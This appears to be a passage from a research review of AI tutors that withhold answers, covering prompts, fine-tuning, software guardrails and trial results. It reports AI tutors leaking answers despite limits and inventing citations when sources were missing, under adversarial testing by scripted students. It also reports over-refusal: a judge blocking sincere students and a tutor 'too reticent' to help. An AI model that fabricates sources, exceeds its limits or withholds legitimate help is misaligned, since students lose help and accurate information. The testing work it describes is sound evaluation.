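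| Tutor's rule (invented numbers) | Gain, 70% student | Gain, 20% student | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hint | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.505 |
| Always give the step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hint to the first, give the step to the second | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.615 |

The two fixed rules give almost the same average, so researchers who compared only averages would conclude that withholding makes no difference. Yet the choice matters a good deal to each student. The second student would learn nearly twice as much from seeing the step, but a tutor with a rule never to tell can't show it. GPT Tutor had such a rule in the Turkish experiment.

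The calculation so far ignores time. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, include it by dividing the expected benefit of a form of help by its expected cost:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] ÷ [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc].

Here P is the chance of success, Sb and Fb are the benefits of succeeding and failing, and Sc and Fc are what each requires, for instance in minutes. The top line has the same form as the calculation above. Suppose that working through a hint takes three minutes whether or not the student succeeds, and reading the step takes two. Hinting then produces more learning per minute only if the chance of success is above 72%. If the hint takes four minutes, hinting can at best match reading the step, even with a student who is certain to succeed.

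Some evidence suggests that pace matters with current models. In the quantitative sessions that Northcutt and colleagues ran in 2026, students whose AI tutors replied faster sent more messages. Students who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right improved more on the unaided test. These are correlations, and keener students may have done more of everything. The time a tutor saves by giving a step also helps only if the student spends it on another problem. A student in a one-hour tutoring session probably will, but one doing homework may finish early instead.

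To use the formula, a tutor would need to know the benefits, drawbacks and chance of success for a particular student and step. Pavlik and Koedinger planned to estimate these from logs of students' work. They reported a working model for how far apart to space practice, but had only made progress on finding the right mix of examples and problems. Choosing between a hint and an answer during a conversation is even harder, because the chance of success depends on how good the hint is.

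### Experiments on asking and telling

In *The More the Merrier?*, Chi, VanLehn and Litman (2010) tested this choice directly with Cordillera, a program that taught introductory college physics through dialogue in ordinary English. At each point the program could either ask the student for the next step or state it. In a problem about a moving rock, for example, it could ask which principle would give the rock's speed and then ask for the equation, or it could say that the definition of kinetic energy applied and write the equation itself.

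The researchers used reinforcement learning to decide when the program should ask. Here, that meant using records of earlier students to estimate which choices tended to lead to larger test gains. They computed one set of rules meant to increase learning and another meant to reduce it. They randomly assigned college students who had never taken college physics to one version or the other, and 57 finished the study in the summer of 2009. Both groups worked through the same seven problems with the same scripts. A person behind the scenes matched students' replies to a list of expected ones, so that the program's errors in interpreting English wouldn't distort the results, but this person made no teaching decisions.

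The program chose between asking and telling about 260 times per student. Both versions asked about 76% of the time, and both groups spent a little over four hours with the program. But students with the better rules scored 0.86 SD higher on the final test, after adjusting for pretest scores. With the better rules, the program asked more often than with the worse ones on some principles, such as kinetic energy, and less often on others, such as the conservation of energy. So the difference came from when the program asked, and had little to do with how often.

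The 0.86 SD is the gap between rules designed to be good and rules designed to be bad, so a school shouldn't expect that gain over an ordinary tutor. Even the students with the bad rules learned something. The experiment also didn't include a version that always asked or always told, and the final test was identical to the first. The experiment is strong evidence that the timing of questions can matter, but weaker evidence of how much a real tutor could improve.

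The rules were hard to interpret. For kinetic energy, the better version's rules clearly favored telling in only one of eight possible situations, when the step was easy, the tutor had been using a lot of physics terms, and its messages had been short. On difficult steps, the rules favored either asking or neither option. That doesn't fit the simple idea of telling students the hard steps and asking for the easy ones. Chi and colleagues remark that the rules were unlike most rules researchers had drawn from watching human tutors.

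Several earlier experiments kept the content fixed and varied how much human tutors or programs interacted with students. Most found no significant difference in learning, though studies have been classified differently. Rosé, Moore and colleagues concluded from a 2001 comparison that Socratic tutoring, which relies on questions, was better than explaining, but Chi and colleagues list the same work among the studies that found no significant difference. Chi, Jordan and VanLehn suggest that the human tutors and programs in such studies were bad at choosing when to ask. If so, an AI tutor that asks a question in every message may be no better than one that asks half as many.

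Telling students everything can fail badly too. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which adults taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

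### Telling after an attempt

Designers of withholding tutors can reply that a good tutor can adjust how much help it gives. It can ask for an attempt, give a hint, and explain the step if the student is still stuck. VanLehn and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 7 − 2x = 5x, which a student has wrongly turned into 5x = 5x. The tutor asks for the value of 7 − 2x when x is 3, and the student correctly gets 1. The tutor then points out that the student multiplied before subtracting, and asks whether 7 − 2x can become 5x. The student sees that it can't and, after a sign error, solves the equation. The tutor explained the rule only after the student had made the mistake and done a calculation that exposed it.

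In the invented example, this changes the threshold considerably. Suppose a student who fails after a hint is then given the step and gains 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 from being given it at once, because the failed attempt was tiring. The expected gain from hinting first is now 0.4 + 0.6p, so hinting is better whenever the chance of success is above about 17%. If Kapur is right that a failed attempt prepares students for the explanation, the gain after failing could be more than 0.5. Hinting first would then always be better, unless it took too long.

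Holding back help can teach more only if the student makes a real attempt. A student who knows that the answer will eventually appear can just wait for it. Researchers call it "gaming the system" when students get answers by exploiting the software's hints and feedback instead of thinking about the problem. For example, students click through the hints until they reach the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepts one.

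Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), observed 70 American students aged about 12 to 14 while they used a maths program to learn about scatterplots. Observers discreetly watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, about eight times in all. Students gamed the program only 3% of the time, but 24% of them did so at least once. Those who gamed more scored lower on the test afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge and general achievement. Chatting, staring into space and other distractions were not significantly linked to scores.

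Eight students gamed heavily, and all of them had scored 17% or less on the pretest. They averaged 44% afterwards, compared with 68% for the 24 students who had started equally low and whom nobody saw gaming. With only eight students in one group, this large gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and it is unclear whether gaming caused it. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) shows how hard such questions are to answer. A tutor's help harmed learning according to two of the paper's methods, but improved it according to a third.

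Baker and colleagues doubt that boredom explains gaming, since heavy gamers were off task in other ways about as often as everyone else. They suggest that these students may care more about finishing than about learning, or may game on the steps they find hardest. If the second explanation is right, students click through the hints because the hints aren't enough, and giving the step is then the better choice by the break-even calculation. But the 24 students who knew just as little and didn't game still learned a great deal, so low knowledge alone doesn't make hints useless.

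Some designers responded by removing the last hint or adding a delay before each new one. In 2004 there was no conclusive evidence that either worked, and removing the last hint means that the tutor once again never gives the answer. Baker and colleagues warned that students could keep finding new tricks, and that such changes could harm the majority who used the help properly. They recommended that the software detect gaming as it happens and respond only to the students who do it. A tutor that follows this advice has to distinguish a student who is stuck from one who is waiting for the answer, even though both may type "I don't know".

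## How a tutor is made to withhold answers

A language model that can solve 2 + 3x = 20 will normally just solve it, because companies tune their chatbots to give users what they ask for. Designers can turn the model into a tutor that withholds answers by writing instructions that it receives before the student's first message, training it on examples of tutoring, or placing other software between the model and the student to control what gets through. Many tutors combine these methods.

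### Instructions in the prompt

The quickest way to make a tutor withhold answers is to give the model written instructions, called a system prompt. Companies train their models to give the system prompt priority over what the user types, so a rule such as "do not reveal the answer" should hold even when a student asks for the answer. GPT Tutor, the withholding tutor in the Turkish experiment, worked this way.

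ChatGPT's study mode, which appeared in July 2025, also began as a system prompt. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI wrote the prompt with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. It chose this approach so that it could revise the behaviour quickly in response to student feedback, and it accepted some inconsistency and mistakes in return. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer. It suggests asking for hints instead, which helps only students who don't want the answer.

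Anthropic introduced a learning mode for its Claude chatbot in April 2025, at first for universities, and opened it to everyone that August. VentureBeat reported at the time that the mode used modified system prompts rather than a specially trained model. Anthropic's current page for universities, *Navigating AI in higher education together*, describes the mode as asking questions that help students find the answers themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a Learning style in which it writes most of the program but leaves small, important pieces for the user. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, the software adds the style's instructions to the system prompt and reminds the model of them during the conversation, presumably because models can drift from their opening instructions.

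Google's equivalent, Guided Learning, also arrived in August 2025, as an option that users select in its Gemini chatbot. In *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race*, McKay noted that students could easily switch back to direct answers. They could do the same in the other two companies' modes. However well the prompts behind these modes work, they withhold answers only from students who choose to use them.

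OpenAI has since let parents set "Study hours", during which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode, and let administrators of some university accounts require the mode. Since August 2026, students of any age whose schools allow it have been able to hover over an assignment in Google Classroom, select "Learn with Gemini", and get guided help or practice quizzes based on their class materials. School administrators can switch Gemini off, but Google (2026) mentions no setting that would limit students to guided help.

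### Training a model to tutor

Google created LearnLM, a family of models with extra training in how to teach, because it had concluded that "simply improving prompting wasn't enough" (Heymans, 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini*).

*LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM Team, 2024) describes a method for training a model to adopt the tutoring style its instructions describe, rather than one fixed style. Teachers and software companies had told the team that they wanted different behaviour for different ages and subjects, and that they mainly needed a model to obey their instructions even when a student tried to get round them. So each training conversation began with a system prompt describing how its tutor behaved. The prompts had to be specific, because a vague prompt doesn't help the model predict the tutor's next message, and the model learns to ignore it.

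LearnLM first learned to imitate these conversations. Human raters then scored sample replies on how closely the replies followed the instructions, and the team trained a second model to predict those scores. The team then trained LearnLM to write replies that the second model would score highly. They found this stage much more effective than imitation, because raters could notice subtle differences in how well a tutor followed its instructions over a long conversation.

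To test the result, teaching experts played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts read the transcripts. Every model received the same system prompts, so the comparison between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it came from, shows what training added to a prompt. The readers preferred LearnLM by an average of 13%, on a scale where zero means no preference. But the experts who had played the students had no substantial preference between the two. One of them found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed one. A tutor can evidently look better to someone reading the transcript than it feels to the person asking for help, and neither kind of rating measures learning. (Google later tested Guided Learning in schools.)

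Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SocraticLM*, trained a model to tutor in one fixed style, leading students through a problem with questions and explaining steps along the way. They needed far more tutoring conversations than they could collect from teachers, so they had three copies of GPT-4 write them. One copy played a teacher, another played students with various weaknesses, and a third, the "dean", checked the teacher's messages before the student saw them.

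In one example, Julie reads 12 pages of a book on one day and twice as many the next, and the student says Julie read 12 pages on the second day. The teacher's draft reminded the student that Julie had read twice as many, then asked for 12 times 2. This didn't give the answer, 24, but it gave away the only step that required thought. The dean objected that the draft set the student a calculation instead of pointing out the mistake, and changed the question to how many pages Julie had read on the second day, so the student had to work out what to multiply.

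The researchers produced 35,000 such conversations about primary-school maths and used them to train a small open model. In blind comparisons, people preferred its replies to GPT-4's more often than the reverse, by a margin of 24% of all comparisons. The test conversations covered different problems but came from the same simulation as the training data, so this is weak evidence about how the model would do with real children.

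Training also had side effects. Training the model only on tutoring conversations cut its accuracy on a standard set of word problems from 62% to 31%. A further round of training on a small number of ordinary solved problems brought it back to 61%. The model recognised 98% of students' correct answers when its training included extra examples of correct answers, but only 58% without them, probably because so many of the remaining examples were mistakes. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (2025), training improved programming tutors' ratings for guiding students with questions by up to 25.4% but made their explanations of concepts less accurate.

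These losses are more of a concern for small models with narrow training than for the largest models. Google avoided the problem by mixing its tutoring examples into Gemini's general training, and it now tells school administrators that Gemini 3.1 Pro incorporates LearnLM. Few schools or small companies could do the same. The LearnLM team judged that training a separate model for each product was impractical because it is expensive and better general models keep arriving. The team expected most developers to continue to rely on prompts.

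### Enforcing the limit outside the model

A prompt or extra training makes a model less likely to give the answer, but neither guarantees that it won't. Students who are tired or short of time will press a tutor for the answer, sometimes repeatedly, and the model has to withhold it every time. Some designers have therefore moved the rules into ordinary software, where a student's arguments can't change them.

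The simplest rules apply to the student. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a tutor for an introductory programming course at Ashoka University in India that accepted eight questions a day. Students had to explain what they understood and what they had tried before it would reply, and then write what they had learned. Over three weeks their questions became more precise, and about 75% of students regularly wrote thoughtful reflections. The study had no comparison group, and some students tried to avoid the reflections or to get solutions by rewording their requests.

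Pisan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington Bothell, went further in August 2026 by controlling each reply. He built a tutor for two undergraduate courses in data structures, the ways programs organise information. It uses general models without extra training. Its hint ladder has eight rungs, and before each reply the software sets the highest rung the tutor may use. The invented examples here concern a student whose program should print a list of five items but tries to print a sixth.

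| Rung | Help allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement | Most of this works, so keep going. |
| H1 | Restating the problem | The program should print each of the five items once. |
| H2 | Pointing to a concept or slide | Look again at how C++ numbers the items in a list. |
| H3 | A question about the next step | What is the counter's value on the last pass? |
| H4 | The approach in words, without code | Write down the counter on each pass and compare it with the positions in the list. |
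| H5 | A worked example of a different problem | A finished program that adds up seven daily temperatures, with an explanation |
| H6 | An outline with the key lines blank | The loop, without its stopping condition |
| H7 | The full solution | The corrected program |

A conventional program with no language model sets the ceiling, the highest rung allowed for that reply. It looks up how well the student has mastered the topic and gives weaker students a higher ceiling than stronger ones, as the expertise reversal effect would suggest. If a question involves several topics, the program uses the student's weakest one. The ceiling drops almost to zero during an exam, and only the instructor can raise it to H7.

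A small language model first classifies the student's message. It can pass this program only a label from a fixed list, such as a question, an attempt or a demand for the solution, along with the topics involved and whether the message contains code. The program never receives the message itself, so pleading or arguing has no direct effect on the ceiling. Demanding the answer doesn't lower the ceiling either, so students aren't punished for impatience.

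The drawback is that records describe what the student could do before, so a good student who is badly stuck on one step looks like someone who needs little help. Pisan's tutor also can't follow a failed hint with the solution unless an instructor has allowed it. But a weak student can get a worked example of a similar problem at H5, the kind of help that did well in Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments.

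Once the program has set the ceiling, it writes the limit into the instructions for the main model, which drafts the reply. Two checks follow:

- A detector searches the draft for solution code, using fixed rules about what C++ looks like. It holds back each block of code until the block is complete, then releases it or replaces it with a short message. Below H5 it also removes fragments. It can't recognise a solution explained in plain English.
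- A second language model judges risky replies, such as those about code when the ceiling allows none. It sees the ceiling, the draft and any course materials that the software has looked up, but not the student's message, so the student can't influence it directly. It can approve the draft, send it back with a reason, or block it. If the main model's second attempt still contains forbidden code, the student gets a standard pointer instead.

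### Leaking the answer and refusing honest help

Such a system can fail by leaking, which means giving more help than the ceiling allows, or by refusing help to a student who is honestly stuck. An evaluation has to measure both, because a tutor that replied "keep trying" to every message would never leak. Pisan considers over-refusal the more harmful error, because frustrated students may return to an ordinary chatbot.

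He tested for both failures with scripted students. Some asked sincerely for help, while others pressed for the solution or tried to trick the tutor. For the students who pressed or tried tricks, he wanted at least 95% of the tutor's replies to stay within the ceiling, as assessed afterwards by a stronger model. For the sincere students, he wanted the judge to send back no more than 5% of drafts and block none. Each run had about two dozen student messages and cost less than a dollar.

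| Run | Replies within the ceiling, under pressure | Drafts to sincere students sent back | Main changes before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 77% | 43% | – |
| 2 | 96% | 43% | Stricter code detector; higher ceiling for students who show faulty code |
| 3 | 96% | 0% | No invented citations; the higher ceiling covers any question about code |
| Final | 100% | 0% | No naming of the error; general programming facts need no source |

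In the first run, only 54% of replies appeared to be within the ceiling. But the reviewing model hadn't received the course materials the tutor was quoting, so it rejected legitimate references as unsupported. When Pisan sorted the rejections by cause, about half had nothing to do with giving too much help. Most of the real leaks were pieces of code short enough to get past the detector, which he then made stricter.

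The refusals were harder to fix. Students who had done well in the past had low ceilings, so when one of them showed a faulty program and asked what was wrong, almost any useful reply broke the rules. The problem was the low ceiling, since the judge was applying its instructions correctly. Pisan raised the ceiling to H4 for students who showed faulty code, but the judge still sent back 43% of the drafts in the next run.

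He then had the judge record its reasons. Two-thirds of the remaining rejections were for invented citations. The model had been instructed to base its claims on course materials, and when the software found nothing relevant, the model made up a plausible source. The other third were for code that exceeded the ceiling. The software had labelled "here is my code, what is wrong?" as a question instead of an attempt, so it hadn't applied the higher ceiling.

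The last kind of leak contained no code. The tutor told a student, in effect, that the program used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". A detector looking for C++ would miss that sentence, which sounds like an ordinary explanation. But finding the error is most of the work in a debugging exercise, and a student who reads that sentence can fix the program by changing one symbol, without learning why the loop ran once too often. Pisan changed the instructions for the lower rungs so that the tutor would point to the faulty part of the program and ask one question about it, without naming the error or the correction.

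VanLehn's first hint for 5x = 20 follows the same rule. A reasonable objection is that a student who has searched for an hour may learn more from hearing what is wrong than from another question. VanLehn's physics students sometimes learned from an explanation once they were stuck. Whether naming the error is a leak depends on what the exercise is meant to teach and on how long the student has already tried, a factor Pisan's rule leaves out.

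The final scores are less reliable than they look. Even if all two dozen messages had counted towards one measure, a run without failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Each measure used only some of the messages, and a figure of 43% could be as few as three drafts out of seven. Pisan also tested the tutor on the same scripts he had repeatedly used to correct it, so the final run shows that he fixed the failures he had found, but new students will ask questions that the scripts didn't include. Some of the improvement also came from changing the judge's rules, for example by letting the tutor state general facts about C++ without a source. That was probably right, but it changed what counted as a failure.

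No real students took part, and Pisan doesn't claim that the tutor improves learning. He plans a trial comparing students who have no tutor, the withholding tutor, or the same tutor with full explanations allowed, with an unaided test two weeks after a unit. This three-group design is needed to isolate the effect of withholding.

### Hints for questions with one-word answers

Pisan's detector works because C++ looks different from English. In most subjects the answer is made of the same words as the hints, and the line between the two is much less clear. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, studied this problem with short science questions. They define a hint by what it leaves for the student to do:

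P(correct answer | question, hint) < 1.

A student who has read the hint must still have some chance of getting the answer wrong. This limit is very loose, since it would allow a hint that leads 99 students out of 100 to the right answer. Leaking the answer is hard to avoid because a useful hint has to make a correct answer more likely.

The researchers had 18 open models write hints for 1,000 questions in biology, chemistry, physics and geology. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so they were much weaker than the best models of 2026. Each wrote one set of four hints in advance, and another set that responded to wrong answers. To measure how informative the hints were, software compared how well a language model answered the questions with and without them. To measure how often the hints gave away the answer, the software searched for it in the text and had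 a language model look for subtler disclosures.

As the definition would suggest, improving one score tended to worsen the other. Hints that responded to wrong answers tended to reveal more of the answer and repeat themselves more than hints written in advance. This is a problem for tutors built on language models, because adapting to the student is supposed to be their main advantage over older software. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the wrong answers were the incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, which a real student might never have given.

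Mistral-Small-24b had the best overall score, so the researchers used it in a study with 41 adults, most of them university graduates. Each person answered ten questions without hints, ten with hints written in advance and ten with hints based on their attempts. One question was about which biological kingdom *Candida* and *Trichophyton* belong to. A participant guessed worms, and the first hint pointed out that worms aren't a kingdom. The participant then guessed bacteria, and after a hint that mentioned athlete's foot and thrush, answered fungus.

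People answered about 22% more questions during practice when they could ask for hints, but the study did not test them without hints afterward. Participants said they had learned something new from only 27% of the 1,149 hints they rated. Hints helped least when the question contained unfamiliar words, and one participant saw no point in asking for a hint about terms they didn't know.

Participants also disagreed about what made a hint good. One hint gave only the first letter of the answer. Some people liked such hints because they narrowed the possibilities, while others objected that they taught nothing about the subject. Searching the hint for the answer's name would not have flagged it. In general, the automatic scores only partly matched participants' opinions.

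## What trials of withholding tutors have found

A tutor can consistently withhold answers and still not improve learning. In the Turkish experiment of 2023, students who had practised with a withholding tutor did no better on the exam than students who had practised with a textbook. Researchers have since tested newer models and more elaborate tutors, mostly with better results. But they compared these tutors with very different alternatives: a physics class, a human tutor, a pre-written hint, unrelated videos, or the same software without the AI.

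Many early trials were also too small to detect a realistic gain. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a review of experiments with ChatGPT in education that were published between late 2022 and early 2025. Of the 44 that measured learning, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had about 36 students. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of nearly half an SD, so even a gain of 0.37 SD, the average for human tutoring, could be indistinguishable from chance.

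### Compared with lessons and human tutors

One of the best-known successes is a Harvard trial with 194 physics students, published by Kestin, Miller and colleagues in 2025. Students learned more from an AI tutor than from the course's usual classes, in which they work actively on problems. The researchers had given the tutor correct solutions, which removed one source of error. Kelly Miller called the result "shocking" in the Harvard Gazette (2024) because the course was already very well taught.

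The trial set a demanding comparison by testing the tutor against a good class, but the two differed in more than how the tutor handled answers. Students with the tutor worked alone and set their own pace, while the class moved together, and either difference could have mattered as much as the handling of answers. The researchers recommend AI tutoring for students' first substantial introduction to difficult material, which would free class time for harder problems and group work. That fits the Berlin experiment, in which a chatbot helped students understand a textbook.

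Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor that gives hints first and the solution last, in Ghana. In their 2024 paper, students who had Rori gained a little over a third of a standard deviation more than students who didn't. But Oreopoulos and colleagues describe Rori as supplemental tutoring, so the students who had it also did more maths than those who didn't. Extra worksheets might have produced some of the same gain.

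*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor, LearnLM, with human tutors. Eedi runs a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools worked through its short units of multiple-choice questions. The platform had randomly assigned students to one of two kinds of help if they got the first question of a unit wrong. Some received pre-written hints, each addressing a particular wrong answer, and the others had typed chats with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a person working alone or to LearnLM, with a person checking every LearnLM message before the student saw it.

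The researchers instructed LearnLM to ask questions that would lead students to find their own mistakes. They also gave it the question each student had missed, the student's answer, and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer. LearnLM therefore started each chat with a diagnosis that people had prepared, which most AI tutors don't have.

| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on a second try at the same question | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
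|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second try came straight after a conversation about the same question, so it is weak evidence of learning. The first question of the next unit is a better test, because students answered it before receiving any help with it. On that question, students who had chatted with LearnLM did 10 points better than those who had read a hint, and the researchers were almost certain that this gap was real. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is less certain. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%.

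LearnLM achieved that lead with expert tutors supervising it. The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only a character or two, usually an emoji. They edited or rewrote the rest, most often to avoid frustrating the student. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. Because the tutors softened the withholding when it stopped being useful, the trial can't show how LearnLM would have done without them.

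The trial's most quoted safety figure is an error rate of 0.1%, which is probably too low. After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The researchers divided those five errors by all 3,617 drafts, although the review left out any error that a tutor had approved without noticing. The review also counted only factual errors, so it could miss a question about a mistake the student never made, because such a question states nothing false.

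With Tutor CoPilot, a human tutor talks to the student, and an AI suggests to the tutor what to say. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned tutors of American school students to work with or without it. According to a summary by Oreopoulos and colleagues, students whose tutors had the AI were more likely to master maths topics, with especially large gains where the tutor had started with a low rating. Tutors with the AI also asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. This is encouraging for withholding, but the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from giving fewer answers, because the AI's suggestions can also improve a weak tutor's explanations.

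Northcutt and colleagues tested AI tutors without supervisors in a GRE trial with 2,383 adults. They call the AI tutors "equivalent" to human ones because the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within the margin they set, 0.25 SD or 4.09 percentage points. The interval ran from 2.18 points in favour of the humans to 1.03 points in favour of the AI.

In separate analyses, they passed on the maths questions but not on the verbal ones, where students with human tutors gained about 2.2 points more. The comparison also includes only 140 sessions with human tutors, and 102 of these are statistically linked because they shared tutors or students, which makes the margin of error uncertain. Leaving out each human tutor in turn didn't change the overall result.

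The AI groups led the students who watched unrelated videos by 6.15 points. But the video group did no practice problems, as Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge, and still gained about 8 points after looking over their mistakes for five minutes. An hour of practicing GRE questions alone might have closed much of the gap.

These tutors also didn't consistently withhold answers. They were instructed to teach, "not to hand over answers", but could decide when to explain something directly. Most asked students early on to attempt a problem. Yet a software search of the transcripts found long messages containing what looked like a solution or calculation in 41% of sessions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 96% with Claude Opus 5. The trial is therefore evidence about capable models that choose when to ask questions and when to explain.

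Across the 13 tutors, students objected to the AI's answers on 523 of 21,769 maths problems (2.4%) and 120 of 23,694 verbal problems (0.5%). In maths, students objected less often to models whose examples and answer keys experts had rated more accurate, which suggests that many objections were responses to real errors. A student who trusted a wrong answer would not have objected, so the rates could understate how often the AI was wrong.

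### The same software with and without AI

The NUMI trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues is the closest test so far of what a guarded AI tutor adds to ordinary school software. In 20 Tennessee schools, 6,997 students used the platform for one class period, about half of them with the AI tutor.

Before attempting a problem, a student using NUMI's tutor can press "Help me get started" to see a short introduction to the method and choose between two possible first steps, one of which reflects a common misconception. After a wrong answer, the tutor names the likely misconception and goes through the solution, asking a question at each step. It never states the final answer. A second model checks each draft reply for correctness before the student sees it.

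Both groups could see worked solutions, however. Without AI, the software showed the full solution after every wrong answer. With AI, a student's first mistake led to a guided walkthrough. After later mistakes, the software alternated between showing the written solution and giving another walkthrough. The practice page also had a "Solution" button. The tutor itself withheld answers, but because students could get them elsewhere on the platform, the trial compares guidance plus solutions with solutions alone. Students then went on to a different question, which limited what they could gain by copying.

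The researchers also randomly assigned about half the students to a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before leaving the first exercise. Before the trial, the researchers had registered the prediction that students who can't move on after a mistake have more reason to use the tutor.

Under the mastery rule, students with AI recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts but took longer:

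| After a wrong answer in the first exercise | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct | 32% | 40% |
| Attempts until the next correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |

These figures measure performance during practice, because students still had the tutor on the next question. They could press "Help me get started" there, and the researchers estimate that this button accounts for most of the advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second question, students with AI were 9.4 points more likely to get the third right. At least 5.9 of those points remained after the researchers adjusted for the button, so the walkthroughs probably helped too.

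The AI group also got the first question wrong less often, 55% of the time compared with 64%. No walkthrough had happened yet, so the button must have caused most of that difference. The lower error rate also means that the table compares somewhat different sets of students, because some who would have made a mistake without AI didn't make one with it.

The extra help took time from other work. Without the mastery rule, students with AI completed about one question fewer in the first exercise than students without AI, who averaged 5.2, and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. With the rule, they completed almost three fewer. They also completed less of the second, harder exercise. The tutor therefore had to teach more per question for its students to learn as much as the others.

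The unaided test a week later had two questions on the topic a student had practised and two on the other topic. On the question matching the first exercise, students under the mastery rule scored 40.2% if they had used the AI version and 37.0% if they hadn't. Both groups scored about 34% on the corresponding question from the unpractised topic, which suggests that the tutoring caused the difference. The p-value was 0.065, just above the usual cut-off. The gain of about three points (0.07 SD) is small, but practice without AI had also added only about three points on this question.

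The result looks weaker across the whole trial. Without the mastery rule, students with AI scored 0.041 questions out of two lower on the practised topic than students without AI. With the rule, they scored 0.044 higher. The average effect of assigning the AI was therefore about zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, as the researchers had predicted. But it was smaller and no longer significant on the fairer measure, which subtracts each student's score on the unpractised topic.

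Oreopoulos and colleagues also report that the AI raised scores by 5.9 points on harder topics and not at all on easier ones. This finding shouldn't count for much, because the classification doesn't seem to reflect how hard students found the test questions. Students without AI scored 44% on the topics classed as harder and only 30% on those classed as easier.

Among students without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right from 30% to 58%, but it did not improve their scores a week later. Some may have reached the streak by luck or by seeing enough similar questions. A school whose software reports that students have "mastered" a topic should check whether that means more than a streak of correct answers.

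### Choosing the next problem

In the trials so far, researchers varied the help that students received with a problem, but Chung and colleagues varied the problems instead. From January to June 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took a Python programming course with the same withholding tutor, which avoided giving answers until a student had shown substantial effort. Half of the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each new problem for the other half.

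Older tutoring programs estimate what a student knows from right and wrong answers. This works badly for programming, because hardly anyone writes correct code on the first try, so the estimates would show no learning. Chung and colleagues instead used a language model to rate how many of a student's attempts were serious and how good the student's conversation with the tutor was. Correcting a program's spacing counted for little, and asking what a line of code does counted for more than asking for the answer.

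From this evidence, the software estimates each student's starting level, the highest level the student could reach in the module, and how fast the student improves. It considers many possible combinations of these values and updates their probabilities after each problem. It then simulates various sequences of upcoming problems at four levels of difficulty, picks the sequence that should lead to the best performance, and gives the student the first problem in it. After the student solves that problem, the software plans again.

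The students with chosen problems scored 0.15 SD higher on a written final exam, taken in person without devices. The true gain could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.28 SD. The measured gain was 0.22 SD among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the students with chosen problems spent about an hour on each module, at least twice as long as the others, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation. The extra time statistically accounts for nearly the whole gain, but students were not randomly assigned to spend it, and more committed students may have spent longer.

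Chung and colleagues convert 0.15 SD into "six to nine months" of schooling by assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. That would be a remarkable gain from changing the order of problems in a five-month course, and Chung told the Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students were volunteers on a course that could help them get into college. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out or whom the organisers flagged for cheating, among others. Both groups lost similar numbers of students, so the comparison is probably fair, but a school that gave the software to everyone should expect a smaller gain.

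Students whose problems were chosen for them also used the tutor better. They asked for explanations more often and tried to extract the answer less often, according to a language model's ratings of the conversations. A tutor that isn't allowed to give the answer can still make its hints more likely to work by setting a problem within the student's reach.

### Hints compared with answers

Several of these results can be expressed in standard deviations (SD) and compared with the Turkish result. For the Eedi and NUMI trials, the SD comes from right-or-wrong marks on a single question. Such marks vary a lot by chance, so the same amount of learning would look larger in SD on a longer test.

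| Tutor | Comparison group | Difference on the unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors of Northcutt and colleagues | Unrelated videos | +0.38 |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | Pre-written hints | +0.20 |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | Human tutors | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| NUMI, students under the mastery rule | Same software and solutions, no AI | +0.07 (could be chance) |
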